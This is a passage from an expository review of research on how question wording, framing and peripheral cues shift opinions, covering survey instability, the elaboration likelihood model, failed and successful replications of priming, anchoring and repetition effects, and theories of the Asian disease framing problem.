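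When people click "true" without reading the question, their answers don't show that its wording changed their opinions. Surveys that include such answers can therefore make people look much more suggestible than they are.

### No opinion, or too many

Political scientists have two main explanations for why sincere people also give unstable answers. The older one comes from Philip Converse's essay *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), which used a survey that questioned the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, people's answers in one survey poorly predicted their answers in the next, although overall public opinion had barely changed. If people had been gradually changing their minds, answers four years apart should have matched less well than answers two years apart. On the issue Converse studied most closely, whether to leave electric power and housing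 to private business, they matched about equally well, as they would if a small minority held fixed opinions and everyone else answered more or less at random.

Later experiments with invented issues support part of this. When George Bishop and colleagues (1980) asked people in Cincinnati about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, roughly a third gave an opinion. But Christopher Achen argued in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) that answers can also be unstable because vague questions measure opinions poorly, and that opinions look much more stable after correcting for measurement error.

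John Zaller developed the alternative in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In his account most people have not one opinion on an issue but a store of partly conflicting considerations. They answer from whichever few come to mind at that moment, and the wording and the preceding questions affect which ones do. In a simplified version, a person answers from a single consideration picked at random:

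probability of a favourable answer = favourable considerations / all considerations

Suppose a woman has six considerations in favour of a policy and four against. She supports it 60% of the time. If a question's wording makes each consideration against the policy twice as likely to come to mind, the four count as eight, and her support falls to 6/14, or about 43%. A neighbour with ten considerations in favour and none against supports the policy under either wording, because the neighbour has no opposing considerations to recall.

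The two theories therefore differ on how wording affects people with strong views. If Converse is right, wording should move only those without a real opinion. A 43-point gap would then require at least 43% of the public to have no real opinion about helping the poor, which is hard to believe for such a familiar issue. If Zaller is right, caring about an issue does little to stop wording from swaying someone who feels torn. A woman with 60 considerations in favour and 40 against would shift as much as the woman with six and four, however long she had thought about it.

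The evidence fits Zaller better. Jon Krosnick and Schuman reviewed many split-sample experiments in *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects* (1988). Changes to the questions generally affected people who felt strongly, thought the issue important or were sure of their opinion just as much as everyone else. The main exception was adding a middle option, which attracted people with weaker feelings. Roger Tourangeau and colleagues came closer to testing the mechanism in *Belief Accessibility and Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (1989). They found that earlier questions most influenced people who considered the issue important but had mixed beliefs about it.

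The acquiescence surveys add little to the case against Converse. In an interview, IGCC's *American Endorsement of Conspiracy Theories Is Smaller Than You Think*, Seth Hill said he was surprised that strong liberals and strong conservatives had shown more acquiescence than less political people. But that finding relies on the platform whose "postgraduates" proved unreliable. On the better panel, the wording made no significant difference at any level of education when the question was about a claim widely covered in the news in 2024, that pets were being eaten in Springfield, Ohio.

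Neither theory implies that the question persuaded anyone. Converse's respondents had no opinion to change, and Zaller's hold the same considerations after the interview as before it. In Zaller's account, the shift would become overpersuasion if the wording gave some considerations more weight than they deserved, and the respondent went on to hold or act on the opinion she had given as a result.

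## Which other cues move people, and which famous findings failed to replicate?

A message has features besides its wording, such as its speaker, its length, its typeface and how often people have already heard it. The best-known theory of when these features matter is the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the late 1970s and early 1980s. "Elaboration" is their term for careful thought about the arguments on an issue. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) assume that people want to hold correct attitudes but can't examine every message they receive.

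Suppose, to adapt an example from Petty and Cacioppo, that the Secretary of the Treasury proposes a tax reform. One listener is motivated and able to think about the proposal. She works out her own taxes under the new rules and lists the points for and against, so her attitude will depend on whether her thoughts are mostly favourable or unfavourable. In their model, this is the central route. Another listener has no interest in tax, or can't follow the details, and supports the reform because he trusts the Secretary. He has taken the peripheral route, with the Secretary's standing as his cue. Peripheral cues, such as the source's status or the number of arguments, persuade people who don't weigh the arguments themselves. Without a cue, he would have kept his earlier opinion. Most people fall somewhere between these two listeners, and the model predicts that cues matter more as scrutiny declines.

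The model is hard to refute because it allows one feature to work in several ways. An expert's name may be a reason to believe a claim, a shortcut for someone who isn't listening closely, or a prompt to listen more closely. One of these can usually explain whatever an experiment finds.

### The standard test

The usual experiment varies the quality of the arguments, the listener's personal involvement and a cue together. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) played 145 University of Missouri students recorded arguments for requiring a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduation. To vary involvement, half the students read that the change might come the following year, and half that it would take ten years, long after they had left. Half heard strong arguments, such as evidence that test scores had recovered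 at other universities, and half heard weak ones, such as the story of a friend who had taken a similar exam and now had a prestigious job. The cue was the source. Half learned that the recording drew on a report by a national commission under a Princeton professor, and half that the report was by a class at a local high school.

Each version contained eight arguments, which corrected a weakness in earlier work. Chaiken (1980) had found that giving more arguments persuaded involved people, while a likable speaker persuaded uninvolved ones. But a listener can notice that a speech contains six arguments instead of two without weighing any of them, so the number of arguments may also have been a cue.

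The results fitted the model. The quality of the arguments affected students' attitudes more when the exam might apply to them than when it was ten years away. The source's expertise mattered more when the exam was distant, and its effect was statistically significant only then. *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness* (Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, 1983) reports the same pattern for magazine advertisements, where the cue was a sports celebrity instead of an ordinary citizen.

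However, the evidence for the cue's effect was weaker than the evidence for the arguments' effect. The difference in the source's influence between involved and uninvolved students only just reached significance (F = 3.92, p ≈ 0.05). Students also judged the source partly by the strength of its arguments. On an 11-point scale, they rated its qualifications at 7.6 after strong arguments and 4.9 after weak ones, a bigger gap than between the commission (6.8) and the high-school class (5.7).

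A deeper problem is how the researchers decided which arguments were strong. They tested a pool of arguments in advance and classed as "strong" the ones that produced mostly favourable thoughts. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'* (2002) takes up the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe's objection that if supposedly strong arguments failed to persuade attentive listeners, researchers could save the theory by concluding that the arguments hadn't been strong after all. *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* adds experimental evidence that the materials don't separate an argument's strength from its valence, roughly whether it links the proposal to good or bad consequences. So even a student on the central route may be responding to arguments that people generally find appealing, rather than updating as Bayes' rule requires.

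Johnson and Eagly pooled the research in 1989 and found that the effect of involvement also depends on its kind. People whose values were at stake tended to resist persuasion, whereas people who expected practical consequences were more open to strong arguments. In one experiment in *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, the pattern that Petty and Cacioppo predicted for practical consequences appeared only among people who knew little about the topic.

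### The dispute over Many Labs 3

The model also predicts that some people are more sensitive than others to the quality of arguments. Psychologists use a questionnaire to measure "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. In 1983, Cacioppo, Petty and Katherine Morris studied about 110 students with high or low scores. They gave the students strong or weak arguments for comprehensive exams, and the high scorers distinguished more sharply between the two.

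*Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016), a successor to the project that replicated the disease problem, tried to repeat this with 2,365 students at 20 North American universities and found no sign of the effect. Its partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that an effect explains after setting aside what the other factors explain, was 0.17 in the original study and about 0.00005 in the replication. Students rated the strong arguments more highly than the weak ones, but argument strength explained only about 3% of that variation, compared with 59% in 1983.

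The procedure may explain part of the failure. Ebersole and colleagues measured need for cognition with only six questions, and the answers were less consistent with each other than on the full questionnaire. They doubted that this could have removed the effect completely in such a large sample. They also considered whether the difference between strong and weak arguments had become too small for need for cognition to influence it. But at universities where students distinguished more sharply between the arguments, the effect of need for cognition was no larger, and if anything smaller.

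Petty and Cacioppo replied that the project's choices of method had predictably weakened the test. In 2017, Andrew Luttrell, Petty and Mengran Xu ran an experiment with both the Many Labs procedure and their own revised version, and found the predicted effect only with the revised version. Wegener and Fabrigar (2018), in *Holding replication studies to mainstream standards of evidence*, want both sides to do this kind of work. They argue that a failed replication teaches little about a theory if the result has several possible explanations and nobody tests them.

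Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, repeated the new experiment at nine locations with 1,219 people. The revised procedure produced the effect again, but it was much smaller, with an f² of 0.025, whereas the 1983 result works out at about 0.20. They could not confirm that the revised procedure was better than the Many Labs one, because the difference was not significant (p = 0.135). They still recommended the revised procedure for future work, with large samples.

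People who enjoy thinking therefore probably respond somewhat more to the quality of arguments, but the difference is far smaller than the original experiment suggested. Neither side tested the other half of the theory, that inattentive people rely on peripheral cues, because these experiments included no such cues. The evidence for that claim still comes mostly from older experiments with small groups, and researchers have to check each cue separately.

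### Numbers that pull estimates towards them

An anchor is a number that a person sees before estimating a quantity. In 1974, Tversky and Kahneman reported an experiment with a wheel of fortune that they had rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. They then asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median answer was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. Dividing the gap between the answers by the gap between the anchors shows how much of the anchor carried over:

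(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 ≈ 0.36

A result of 0 would mean that people had ignored the wheel, and a result of 1 would mean that their answers had moved by as much as the anchor did.

The first Many Labs project repeated four anchoring questions from a 1995 study by Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman, such as the distance from San Francisco to New York. The original effect was d = 0.93, and the replications ranged from 1.17 to 2.42, a rare case of a famous effect growing. But the researchers told participants either that the distance was more than 1,500 miles or that it was less than 6,000. Both statements are true and give some information about the answer, so not all of the shift comes from an irrelevant cue.

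The evidence for anchoring is much weaker when the anchor is plainly random. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) generated random numbers in front of participants and found little effect on the prices people named for goods. Konstantinos Ioannidis and colleagues (2020) rolled a die and found no effect. Augenblick and colleagues' participants similarly ignored worthless cards.

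But a lack of information can't be the whole explanation. The wheel of fortune also looked random. Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler (1997) asked one group whether Mahatma Gandhi had died before or after the age of 9, and another group whether he had died before or after 140. Nobody could have taken either number as a hint, yet the first group's average guess was 50 and the second's was 67. One common explanation is that considering a number, even to reject it, brings to mind facts that fit it.

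### Repetition and ease

People are more likely to believe a statement they have seen or heard before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In 1977, Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had students rate how true plausible statements seemed, such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", in three sessions two weeks apart. Ratings of statements repeated in every session rose from about 4.2 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, while ratings of new statements stayed about the same. Alice Dechêne and colleagues pooled 51 studies in 2010 and found an average effect of d ≈ 0.4 to 0.5, depending on whether they compared repeated statements with their own earlier ratings or with new statements.

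Repetition poses a problem for the elaboration likelihood model, because knowing the truth does not reliably protect people from its effect. Lisa Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that repetition made people more inclined to believe that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots, even when they could name the kilt in a separate test. Perhaps they didn't think to use what they knew. If so, the model could still be right, but a person's knowledge would be a poor guide to whether repetition will sway them.

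The usual explanation is fluency, the ease with which a person takes in information. A familiar sentence is easier to read, and people seem to mistake this ease for a sign of truth. If so, other ways of making a sentence easier to read should also make it more believable. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz (1999) printed statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that stood out clearly or poorly against the background, and people judged the clear ones true slightly more often. But Tobias Vogel and colleagues (2020) found that visual contrast mattered more for judgments of beauty, and repetition more for judgments of truth. Ease of reading on its own influences belief only weakly at best.

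Many Labs 3, by Ebersole and colleagues, tested a related claim, that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The letter K is more common as the third letter of English words than as the first, but words that start with K are easier to think of. In Tversky and Kahneman's original study, 69% of people thought most of the five letters they saw were more common in first place. In the replication, only 52% did (d = 0.09, down from 0.82). The effect was larger (d = 0.50) when the replication used people's estimates of how many times more common one position was than the other, so the size of this effect depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

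### More arguments, and empty ones

In 1984, Petty and Cacioppo tested whether the number of arguments can sway people regardless of quality. Students read three or nine arguments, either strong or weak, for comprehensive exams. Those who would not be affected by the exams agreed more after reading nine, even if the arguments were weak. Such readers may be following a rule that Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, call "length implies strength". These readers may have learned it from experience, if good cases tend to come with longer and more detailed arguments.

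For involved students, however, adding strong arguments helped the case and adding weak ones harmed it. The number of arguments is therefore not a cue that works on everyone, and a persuader who pads a message may gain inattentive readers but lose attentive ones. No replication on the scale of Many Labs has tested either result. The effect of adding arguments matters in practice because an AI system can easily increase its claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation.

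According to a popular account of a study by Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz (1978), even one argument may be enough to persuade people, whatever it contains. Their experimenter approached people at a university photocopier and asked to go first. When she wanted to copy five pages and gave no reason, 60% agreed. When she added "because I have to make copies", which adds no information, 93% agreed. When she gave a real reason, that she was in a rush, about the same share agreed (94%).

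Those percentages come from groups of 15 or 16 people. Nine out of 15 agreed without a reason and 14 out of 15 with the empty one, a difference of five people. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small groups, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.08 for this comparison, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. When the request was for 20 pages, 24% agreed with or without the empty reason. Valerie Folkes repeated part of the study in 1985 and found that people's willingness depended on which reason they heard, even for small favours, so they were paying some attention. The experiment also measured whether people did a stranger a small favour, not whether an empty reason changed their opinions.

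### Crime as a beast or a virus

Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky (2011) asked people how to reduce crime in an invented city called Addison. Some read that crime was a beast preying on the city and others that it was a virus infecting the city, with the same statistics in both versions. Roughly 70% of the first group proposed more police or tougher punishment, compared with about 55% of the second, who suggested social reforms more often. Few people mentioned the metaphor as an influence.

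Gerard Steen and colleagues (2014) ran four further experiments and added a version without a metaphor. They found that reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, but that the metaphor made no difference. Thibodeau and Boroditsky responded in 2015 with new experiments in which the metaphor had an effect, and argued that opinions on crime had changed in the meantime. A pooled analysis by Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard (2002) had already found that metaphorical messages were only slightly more persuasive than literal ones on average (r = 0.07, or d ≈ 0.14). An effect that small could easily show up in one experiment and not in the next.

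A finding about spatial metaphors for time has replicated better. The sentence "Next Wednesday's meeting has been moved forward two days" could mean that the meeting is now on Monday or on Friday. Boroditsky reported in 2000 that people's answers depended on the pictures they had just interpreted. Pictures that encouraged them to think of themselves as moving through space favoured Friday, and pictures that encouraged them to think of objects as moving favoured Monday. In the original study, 71% gave the answer that matched the pictures. Ebersole and colleagues found 56%, so the effect replicated at less than half its original size (d = 0.26, down from 0.63). However, the sentence is ambiguous, and choosing one reading of it is not the same as changing an opinion.

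### The endorsement of one's own party

In Geoffrey Cohen's *Party over Policy* (2003), students judged either a generous or a strict welfare programme. When the description did not mention parties, liberals preferred the generous programme and conservatives the strict one. When it gave the parties' positions, students tended to support whatever their own party supported, and the programme's content made almost no difference. They still believed they had judged the programme on its content.

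Later experiments found that party endorsements matter, but that people also respond to policy details and arguments. When John Bullock (2011) gave people fuller descriptions of a policy, the descriptions influenced their attitudes at least as much as the parties' positions did. Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand (2023) showed 4,531 Americans arguments on 24 policy issues, sometimes adding that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position. The leader's position often had more influence than the arguments, but people responded to the arguments about as much when they were told their leader disagreed as when they were not told his position.

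This fits poorly with a simple version of the elaboration likelihood model, in which people rely either on arguments or on cues. Tappin and colleagues' participants appear to have added the two together. People would do this if they regarded their leader's position as one more piece of evidence, although the experiment can't show whether participants gave it the right weight.

The source also matters when the message is a single sentence. In the first Many Labs project, Americans agreed more with a remark about living free when they thought George Washington had said it than when they thought Osama bin Laden had (d ≈ 0.3).

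### Flags, banknotes and fonts

Some of the most striking claims were about social priming, the influence of cues that people barely notice. In a study by Travis Carter and colleagues (2011), participants looked at photographs and guessed the time of day. Those whose photographs included a small American flag later gave more conservative answers to political questions (d = 0.50). Eugene Caruso and colleagues (2013) put a faint picture of banknotes behind the instructions on a screen, and people became more favourable to the existing social system (d = 0.80). The first Many Labs project repeated both studies and found effects that were practically zero.

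Carter and others have since suggested that the flag's effect was real but faded as American politics changed, which is possible but hard to test now. The evidence for money priming looks worse. Paul Lodder and colleagues (2019) pooled 246 experiments and found an average effect of about 0.31, but the signs of publication bias were so strong that the true effect could be zero.

Ebersole and colleagues had similar results with two priming effects that depend on bodily metaphors. In the original study of the first effect, 51 Dutch students filled in a questionnaire on a clipboard, and those with a heavy clipboard thought it more important for a university committee to hear students' opinions (d = 0.59). The effect was 0.03 in the replication with 2,285 students, but most answers were near the top of the scale, which left little room for a heavy clipboard to raise them. That limitation does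 not apply to the second effect. In the original study, Polish students who had read about a warm and friendly person judged the room to be warmer (d = 0.86), but the effect was 0.01 in the replication with 3,119 people.

Over a dozen multi-laboratory projects have now tried to replicate social priming effects, with almost no success. Replication Index, a blog on the reliability of psychology, distinguishes social priming from the priming that cognitive psychologists study, in which each person completes many trials. Results from cognitive priming replicate well. For example, people recognise the word "nurse" faster after reading "doctor".

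Adam Alter and colleagues (2007) proposed that hard-to-read print makes people think more carefully. They gave 40 Princeton students three questions with tempting wrong answers. In a clear font, 90% of students made at least one mistake, compared with 35% in a faint grey italic. Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and colleagues (2015) combined that experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it and found that the font made no difference to the number of correct answers, whatever the setting or the ability of the participants. People only took slightly longer to answer when the font was hard to read.

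### What the surviving cues have in common

| Cue | Original effect | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | d = 0.93 | d = 1.17 to 2.42 | Replicates; weak if plainly random |
| Repetition | About 4.2 to 4.7 on a 7-point scale | d ≈ 0.4 to 0.5, pooled | Replicates |
| Clear print | Slightly more statements judged true | Matters more for beauty than for truth | Weak at best |
| Ease of recall (letters) | d = 0.82 | d = 0.09, or 0.50 on another measure | Much weaker, depends on the measure |
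| Number of arguments | Nine beat three among uninvolved readers | No large replication | Plausible, unconfirmed |
| Empty reason | 60% to 93% agreed (small favour) | The reason's content mattered | Doubtful |
| Crime metaphor | About 15 points | No effect in four experiments, then an effect in others | Disputed, probably small |
| Time metaphor | d = 0.63 | d = 0.26 | Replicates at less than half the size |
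| Own party's position | Outweighed the policy's content | Often stronger than arguments, but did not replace them | Replicates in part |
| Flag | d = 0.50 | About 0 | Failed |
| Banknotes | d = 0.80 | About 0 | Failed |
| Heavy clipboard | d = 0.59 | d = 0.03 | Failed |
| Warm description | d = 0.86 | d = 0.01 | Failed |
| Hard-to-read font | 90% to 35% made a mistake | No effect across 17 experiments | Failed |

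In the table, the most reliable cues tend to be closely connected to the judgment itself, such as a number on the same scale as the answer, an earlier encounter with the same statement, a party's position on the same policy, or the differences in wording in the disease problem. Flags, banknotes, clipboards and fonts are part of the surroundings, and their effects disappeared in large samples. The time metaphor is a partial exception, because the pictures had nothing to do with the meeting, but people had to interpret them actively just before reading an ambiguous sentence.

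The quality of the original studies may instead explain which findings replicated. The flag, money, clipboard and font findings each came from a small experiment whose result was only just significant, and such results are often due to chance. Researchers had already found anchoring and repetition effects many times before anyone organised a large replication. The room-temperature finding is an exception, since its original result was highly significant (p < 0.001) and still failed to replicate. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because there are so few cues and the most remote ones also had the weakest original evidence.

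The cues that reliably shift opinions also tend to carry information in everyday life. People usually mention numbers for a reason, and a voter's party often shares her goals, but the weight of a clipboard almost never has anything to do with the question on the form.

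## Is it a mistake to be moved by wording?

The cues that reliably shift opinions often carry some information, so perhaps people are right to respond to them. The disease problem looks like a clear counterexample, because its two wordings describe the same programmes. In a 1986 article, Tversky and Kahneman used the term "description invariance" for the requirement that equivalent descriptions lead to the same choice. They thought it so basic that theories of choice usually assume it without saying so. They argued that a theory of how people should choose has to include this requirement, but an accurate theory of how people do choose can't, because people violate it. They concluded that "no theory of choice can be both normatively adequate and descriptively accurate", a line that the psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie quote in their encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects*.

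This kind of inconsistency causes practical problems. If a patient would accept an operation with a 90% survival rate but refuse one with a 10% death rate, her decision depends on which figure the leaflet's writer chose. We can tell that her reasoning has gone wrong without knowing whether the operation is a good idea.

But the argument assumes that both leaflets tell her the same thing, and several psychologists and philosophers reject that assumption. The two best-known explanations of the disease problem are consistent with it, because neither requires the listener to learn anything from the speaker's choice of words.

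### Two explanations of the reversal

According to prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and the wording can set that point. When the options are described by how many people are saved, the reference point is that all 600 die, so every survivor is a gain. When they are described by how many people die, the reference point is that nobody dies. Each further gain or loss also matters slightly less than the one before, so saving 600 people feels less than three times as good as saving 200.

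Kühberger gives the formula that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to people's choices in 1992, with its typical values:

value of gaining x = x^0.88

value of losing x = −2.25 × x^0.88

The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, but the reversal appears even with the stated ones:

- "Saved", certain programme: 200^0.88 ≈ 106
- "Saved", gamble: 1/3 × 600^0.88 ≈ 93
- "Die", certain programme: −2.25 × 400^0.88 ≈ −439
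- "Die", gamble: 2/3 × (−2.25 × 600^0.88) ≈ −418

The certain programme has the higher value under the first wording, and the gamble has the higher value under the second. This reversal comes from the exponent of 0.88. People often attribute it to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. But the figure of 2.25, which represents loss aversion here, multiplies both options in the "die" version, so it can't affect the choice between them.

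According to fuzzy-trace theory, which Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd applied to framing in 1991, people mostly ignore the numbers and reduce each option to its gist, the simplest meaning that still lets them choose. "200 people will be saved" becomes "some people will be saved", and the gamble becomes "some people will be saved or nobody will". Saving some people is better than saving nobody, so people choose the certain programme. When the options are described in terms of deaths, the choice is between "some people will die" and "some people will die or nobody will". People then prefer the gamble because only it offers a chance that nobody dies.

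Researchers can compare the theories by deleting words. In prospect theory, a two-thirds chance of saving nobody adds nothing to the gamble's value, so deleting that phrase should change nothing. In fuzzy-trace theory, the word "nobody" makes the gamble unattractive, so the framing effect should disappear without it. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which the effect usually did disappear when zero outcomes like this one were left out. The effect grew when people saw only the zero outcomes of the gamble. These results don't strictly refute prospect theory, since people may fill in the missing part themselves, but the theory has no rule for what they would fill in.

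Reference points seem to affect choices even without language. Marsh and Kacelnik (2002) trained starlings to expect either one food pellet or seven, then offered them a choice between a certain four pellets and an even chance of two or six. Kühberger considers the resulting framing effect comparable to the one in humans. But the birds' expectations came from experience, so the experiment can't show that a single word such as "saved" can set a reference point.

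### What a speaker's choice of words reveals

In 2003, McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson asked people to describe a four-ounce cup filled to the two-ounce line. People tended to call it half full if it had been empty before (88% did, according to the blog Joyful Public Speaking, 2018). They were more likely to call it half empty if it had been full. Other participants, who got only the description, tended to guess the cup's earlier state correctly. The speakers' choice of words had conveyed information beyond its literal meaning.

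In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) distinguish logical equivalence from information equivalence. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each must be true whenever the other is. They are information-equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to her decision from the speaker's choice between them. Description invariance, the requirement that a decision not depend on how the options are described, is reasonable only for information-equivalent descriptions.

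The two kinds are easy to confuse because researchers tend to think of an experiment as putting a fact directly into someone's head. As Sher and McKenzie point out in *Framing effects and rationality*, a participant knows the cup is half empty only because somebody said so. "The speaker said *half empty*" and "the speaker said *half full*" are different facts that can support different conclusions.

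Bayes' rule shows how much the choice of words can be worth. In an invented example, speakers say "half empty" 70% of the time when a glass was full before and 40% of the time when it was not. A listener who thinks it 50% likely that the glass was full hears "half empty":

likelihood ratio = 0.70 / 0.40 = 1.75

posterior odds = 1 × 1.75 = 1.75

new belief = 1.75 / 2.75 ≈ 64%

If she had heard "half full", the ratio would have been 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5, and her belief would have fallen to about 33%. The two phrases describe the same amount of water, but the belief of a listener who makes no mistake still differs by about 30 points depending on which one she hears.

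The same reasoning applies to food labels. People prefer beef labelled "75% lean" to beef labelled "25% fat", and the traditional explanation is that "lean" has pleasant associations. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) contrast this with the possibility that "75% lean" implies that ground beef is usually less lean than that, while "25% fat" implies that it is usually less fatty. A shopper who draws these inferences has a reason to prefer the first label.

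*The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* (Leong, McKenzie and colleagues, 2017) tested whether such inferences can produce a framing effect by themselves, measuring ratings and inferences in separate groups of students. The first group imagined recruiting a high-school basketball player. Those who read that he made 40% of his shots gave him an average rating of 4.93 out of 10, compared with 3.42 among those who read that he missed 60% (d = 0.81). Students in the second group also read one of the two wordings, but instead of rating the player, they estimated how well a typical player shoots. Their average estimate was 42% of shots made after the "made" wording and 49% after the "missed" wording.

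Each of these estimates then went to a new student, who read a neutral description of the player as making 40% of his shots and missing 60%. Students given an estimate from the "made" group rated him at 5.50, compared with 4.46 for those given one from the "missed" group (d = 0.40). They had all read the same wording, so the difference came from the estimates.

The difference between the ratings was about two-thirds the size of the original one, so pleasant associations may also contribute. The experiment also gave these students an explicit figure for the typical player, whereas people who read an ordinary label may never think about what is typical. It therefore shows that inferences can produce a framing effect, but not how much of an ordinary framing effect comes from them.

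If people rely on wording to fill gaps in their knowledge, experts should rely on it less. Leong and colleagues gave 364 people a six-question quiz about professional basketball and asked them to rate a player described as either making 60% of his free throws or missing 40%. The estimated effect of the wording was 2.27 points for people with no correct answers and 0.56 for people with six. On a medical question, where basketball knowledge didn't help, the effect was about 2.4 points for both groups. This is good evidence for leakage, since the effect of pleasant associations shouldn't depend on knowing the sport. But the pattern only just reached significance (p = 0.036), and an unplanned analysis found it only in women, while men showed no framing effect at any level of knowledge.

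Even where leakage explains a framing effect, it may not justify the effect's full size. Sher and McKenzie claim only that the leaked information justifies such effects "qualitatively", meaning that people move in the right direction, though perhaps too far. To judge whether they move too far, researchers would need to know how often real speakers choose each wording in each situation, and they don't know this for most topics.

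Survey respondents also draw conclusions from the answers a questionnaire offers. In *Response Scales* (1985), Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked Germans how much television they watched each day. One set of answers ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", and another from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half ...". Of the people given the first set, 16% reported more than two and a half hours, compared with 38% of those given the second. Few people keep a record of their viewing, so respondents seem to have assumed that the middle of the scale was typical and placed themselves relative to it. People who saw the longer times also thought the average German watched more.

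The numbers printed on a scale can have a similar effect. In 1991, Schwarz and colleagues asked people how successful they had been in life. When the scale ran from 0 to 10, 34% chose an answer in the lower half, but only 13% did so when it ran from −5 to 5. People take a low positive number to mean little success, but a negative number to mean failure. Reading a scale this way is sensible if the researcher designed it with typical answers in mind. In these experiments, the researchers chose the scales to test their effect, so a reasonable assumption misled people.

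### "200 people" or "at least 200 people"?

The psychologist David Mandel raised a different objection to the disease problem in 2014. He argued that "200 people will be saved" can mean "at least 200 will be saved", because the sentence leaves out what happens to the other 400, some of whom might also survive. If people read it that way, and read "400 people will die" as "at least 400 will die", the two programmes are no longer the same.

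Suppose a reader takes "at least 200" to mean about 250 on average, and "at least 400" to mean about 450. The certain programme then saves 50 more people than the gamble under the first wording and 50 fewer under the second, so her preference should reverse. In Mandel's experiments, most people read the numbers as minimums, and the framing effect vanished when he added the word "exactly". Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson had already disputed this in a 2013 post on the blog *Data Colada*, reporting that the effect survived precise wording. DeKay concludes from the evidence as a whole that one-sided ambiguity may be enough to cause a framing effect but doesn't appear to be necessary.

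The standard problem describes its options unevenly. The description of the certain programme includes only survivors in one version and only deaths in the other, while the description of the gamble includes both outcomes in both versions. DeKay and Shangyi Dou (2024) therefore tested every combination of good, bad and complete descriptions under both wordings, with 906 people online and 521 students. Unexpectedly, a framing effect remained even when both descriptions were complete, but only 97 people took part in that comparison.

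DeKay's replication had 1,697 American adults, 477 of them in the complete comparison. Each person answered four problems, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. The table shows how often people chose the gamble. Its descriptions are adapted to the numbers of the original disease problem.

| Descriptions | "Saved" wording | "Die" wording | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24% | 48% | 24 |
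| Both options complete | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| "200 saved" against "2/3 chance that none are saved"; "400 die" against "1/3 chance that none die" | 11% | 82% | 71 |
| "400 not saved" against "1/3 chance that 600 are saved"; "200 do not die" against "2/3 chance that 600 die" | 62% | 21% | −41 |

The last two rows show that the good or bad outcomes a description mentions can matter far more than whether the problem is worded in terms of saving or dying. DeKay could triple the standard effect or reverse it by changing only what each description left out.

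The complete descriptions also help to explain why Druckman's remedy of stating both outcomes worked. DeKay gave both numbers but used only one verb, as in "200 people are saved and 400 people are not saved", and this removed more than half of the gap. Druckman had used both numbers and both verbs, which may remove the rest. Druckman may also have missed a remaining gap by chance, because earlier studies with complete descriptions were usually too small to detect a gap of ten points reliably.

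Ambiguity can't explain those ten points, because a complete description accounts for everybody. Fuzzy-trace theory predicts most of the other results but no effect here. The most successful explanation is a revised version of one that Mandel and Michael Tombu proposed in 2015. In their account, an option is attractive if its description mentions only something good, unattractive if only something bad, and in between if both. DeKay scores these as +1, −1 and 0 and subtracts the certain option's score from the gamble's.

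In his revision, "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "nobody will be saved". When he estimated the difference from the data, the first phrase scored −0.23 instead of −1, and the scores then accounted for the ten-point gap as well. DeKay had not preregistered the revision, so he could have fitted it to a quirk of his own data, but it also fitted the 2024 data better than the other valence and gist explanations. It may still not describe everyone, because Huizenga and colleagues (2023) compared formal models of the framing effect and found that most people's choices fitted a mixture of them.

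The ten-point gap is the hardest part of the disease problem to excuse. A speaker who says "die" instead of "not saved" might be revealing an attitude, and Sher and McKenzie leave open how much such leakage matters in choices between a sure option and a gamble. Without evidence that the wording reveals an attitude, the gap looks like a real failure of description invariance.

### Reasons and recommendations

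The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further than Sher and McKenzie. In *Rational Framing Effects* (2022), he argues that a person can reasonably value one thing differently under two descriptions even when she knows that both describe it. His example is Agamemnon, who must decide whether to sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis so that the Greek fleet can sail. Agamemnon would rather follow Artemis's will than fail his ships, and would rather fail his ships than murder his daughter. Yet he knows that following Artemis's will *is* murdering his daughter. Bermúdez holds that each description brings out a reason that matters, and that a person who insisted on a single neutral description would understand the choice less well.

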